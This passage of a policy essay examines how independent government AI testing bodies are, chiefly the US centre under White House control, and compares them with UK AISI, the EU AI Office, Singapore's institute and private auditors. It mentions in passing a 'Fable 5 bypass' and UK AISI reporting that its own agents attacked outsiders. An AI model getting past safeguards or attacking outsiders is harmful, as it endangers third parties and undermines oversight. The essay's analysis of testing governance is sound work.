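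The halt has not been total, although some accounts describe it that way. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. By mid-November, NIST had also announced guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training and testing. Neither is likely to embarrass the White House or an American developer. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest update on the centre's page. The administration had finished the order's testing framework in August, so that work no longer explains the lack of newer updates.

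On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report's claim that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

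On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports are consistent, but neither establishes that the three officials have moved. An informal arrangement is harder for Congress to challenge, because there may be no written order for it to request.

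### Does closeness to the White House help?

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might politicise the centre's decisions and could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, said the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. In his view, this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

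Officials could also use secrecy to protect themselves. For example, the officials behind the June order would have had a reason to withhold any test results from the centre that supported Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass, and to publish any that supported the government. Readers can't learn much from the centre's reports if they see only the ones that suit the White House.

The argument for a close relationship between the centre and the White House is that independence is of little use if nobody consults the centre. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The Commerce Department took part, but the White House did not name the centre. A national security memo in June also omitted the centre from its section on AI threats. Staff who work beside the president's advisers might be able to warn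 them before they make a decision.

There is little evidence so far that this works. If The Information's account is right, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre in about April, before the memo and Gold Eagle. They may not have taken up the invitation at once, but the centre had no part in either initiative despite their interest.

Supporters also hope that closeness to the White House will bring the centre more money. The White House can request a larger budget, but Congress decides how much the centre gets. The centre can brief the White House without giving it control over reports, just as UK AISI briefed the prime minister on Zero Energy before publishing its results.

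### How companies can influence the testers

CAISI can't buy a closed model before release, so it relies on the developer for access. The developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. There is no well-documented case of a developer cutting off a government laboratory for this reason, but testers might soften a report even if the company makes no threat. By contrast, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results, buys the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't avoid a bad result by refusing to supply one.

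OpenAI, one of the companies that CAISI tests, has talked to administration officials about preserving the centre's power and has publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't oppose all testing, though it may also prefer a civilian office it knows to an intelligence agency. The centre now benefits from the company's political support as well as access to its models.

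Companies can also influence reports through confidentiality terms. A developer has good reason to ask testers to remove trade secrets or instructions for a working attack, and it may spot a factual error in a draft. A right to approve the whole report is much more dangerous, because the company could use it to block an accurate but unwelcome finding. METR, the private research group, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the text. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Every laboratory should disclose such terms so readers know whether the company could have removed something.

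Testers can also limit a developer's influence by keeping the test material secret. In a NIST programme called AITE, outside organisations supply datasets that are not public, and developers submit models for testing on them, according to Defense One (2026). If the data stays secret, a developer can't train its model on the questions. The programme is voluntary, so a developer can still decline to submit its model.

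### Staff who move between laboratories and developers

People who can test a frontier model have often helped build one. Paul Christiano of the American centre and Jade Leung of UK AISI both used to work at OpenAI. Staff also leave the laboratories for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American centre's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025.

Testers who used to work for AI developers know how those companies train models and where they may have cut corners, but they may also hold shares in their old company or have friends there. Testers who hope to work for a developer later have a reason to avoid a quarrel with it. This second problem is harder to avoid at a laboratory that relies on short-term appointments, because most of its experts will soon need another job.

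Laboratories can reduce these conflicts without banning people who have worked for developers. They can require new staff to sell their shares, keep them off tests of their former employer's models for a year or two, and make senior testers wait before joining a company whose model they tested. American law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their financial interests. Barring Burns from testing Anthropic's models would have dealt with most of the conflict in his case, so removing him during a dispute with Anthropic looks more like a judgment about his loyalty than an attempt to manage that conflict.

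### Britain, the EU and Singapore

Singapore's institute is a useful comparison because it belongs to a university and not to a ministry.

| Body | Who controls the leadership? | Who can end access to a closed, unreleased model? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department and, in practice, the White House | The developer | The White House, at least since June 2026 |
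| UK AISI | The Cabinet Office | The developer | The institute publishes regularly, but the law does not protect its right to do so |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The developer, until it places the model on the EU market | The Commission |
| Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University | The developer | Mostly the researchers, though they rarely have such models to report on |

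UK AISI has the best publication record, and has even reported how its own agents attacked outsiders. Its staff are civil servants, whom a minister cannot simply fire. But the government has narrowed the institute's remit and moved it to another department. A future minister could also order it to stop publishing, as American officials did with their centre.

The EU AI Office depends least on companies' goodwill because it has legal powers over models on the EU market. It is less independent of politicians because it is part of the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The Commission could delay an awkward finding to protect the industry or the trade negotiations. The AI Act's panel of independent scientists offers some protection because it can issue warnings without being asked by officials.

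Singapore's researchers can publish in academic journals like other university staff, but the government provides much of the institute's money.

### Evaluators from outside government

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see models that it never releases, which a government laboratory may get no chance to test. However, the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. The pledges also do not give the public a right to see what the evaluators find.

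Some outside evaluators avoid taking money from the companies. METR, for example, has declined payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Declining payment removes one reason to please developers, but METR still needs each developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

In the voluntary White House accord signed on 29 September, six large technology companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether their systems work as designed, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Under deadlines announced on 3 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so the companies choose and pay their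 own auditors.

The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. An independent committee of each company's board should aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor may have few agreed standards to apply at first, and will later check the company against standards that the company helped to write.

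Companies pay their financial auditors too, but since 2002 American law has required a committee of independent directors to hire a listed company's auditor and a separate public board to inspect the auditor's work. The AI accord includes a board committee but has no comparable inspector. Scott Kupor, vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance and pursue enforcement (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). This would require officials with the skill and legal power to check an auditor's work. The force itself has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

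Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an industry-led body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. If the new body charged every developer a compulsory fee and assigned the evaluators itself, no company could replace a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. But the largest developers might dominate it, so a government agency would have to supervise it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes federally funded research centres as assessors. They would be free of that influence, but the government pays them. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine the security of cloud services for federal use.

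Private evaluators can audit records and check a government laboratory's conclusions, but a government that relied on them entirely could no longer tell when they were wrong.

### What would make a laboratory more independent?

Jay Obernolte's bill would write the American centre into law. Five Democratic senators went further in an August 2026 letter, arguing that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a statutory framework (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). A founding statute would stop a president from closing the centre by order, but it might not have prevented the events of 2026, because an office established by law can still lose its director, its money and its freedom to publish.

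The Pentagon's weapons testing office shows that a legal mandate may not be enough to protect a laboratory's independence. Congress created the office and requires it to publish its annual reports online. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts that removed about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office then took all its public reports off its website, and that readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. Officials could easily make the same argument about a report on a model's hacking ability.

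A law should therefore protect the budget as well as the office. Congress could fund the centre for several years at a time and forbid the Commerce Department to spend the money on anything else. It could also charge the largest developers a compulsory fee. The law would have to set the amount, because a fee that companies could negotiate would give them more influence.

A fixed term would help a director only if the law also limited the reasons for dismissal. That protection might have helped Burns, but it would not have kept Fall from resigning. It is also uncertain whether US courts would uphold such limits. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only for cause. The courts might treat the director of a small centre inside NIST differently, but Congress could not be sure of that.

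A duty to publish needs a deadline and a list of what the report must contain. A rule could require the centre to publish a short report within 30 days of a model's release, giving the version tested, the risks covered, the token limit and the main results. Officials could withhold attack methods and details about weapons, but not the fact that a test took place or its overall result. The full version should go to Congress. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO could check whether officials had withheld material for security reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

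Legislators can already ask questions. UK AISI's disclosure about Mythos 5.1 came in a letter to a parliamentary committee. American senators from both parties, including the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds, have written to the White House about AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Officials can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena. Democrats will control the committees of both houses from January 2027, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised investigations. The chairs could ask the centre's staff under oath who stopped the reports and whether anyone has changed a finding.

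Legislative oversight can also become partisan, and a committee that attacks testers whenever it dislikes a result would replace one kind of pressure with another. Regular hearings and Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits are safer than hearings called only after a scandal.

The publication duty should come first, because interference is easier to detect when a report has a deadline and Congress receives the full text. A more independent centre would also need a legal right to test models, because developers cooperate partly out of fear of what the White House might do if they refuse. If Congress freed the centre from the White House but left access voluntary, the centre would depend even more on the companies it tests.
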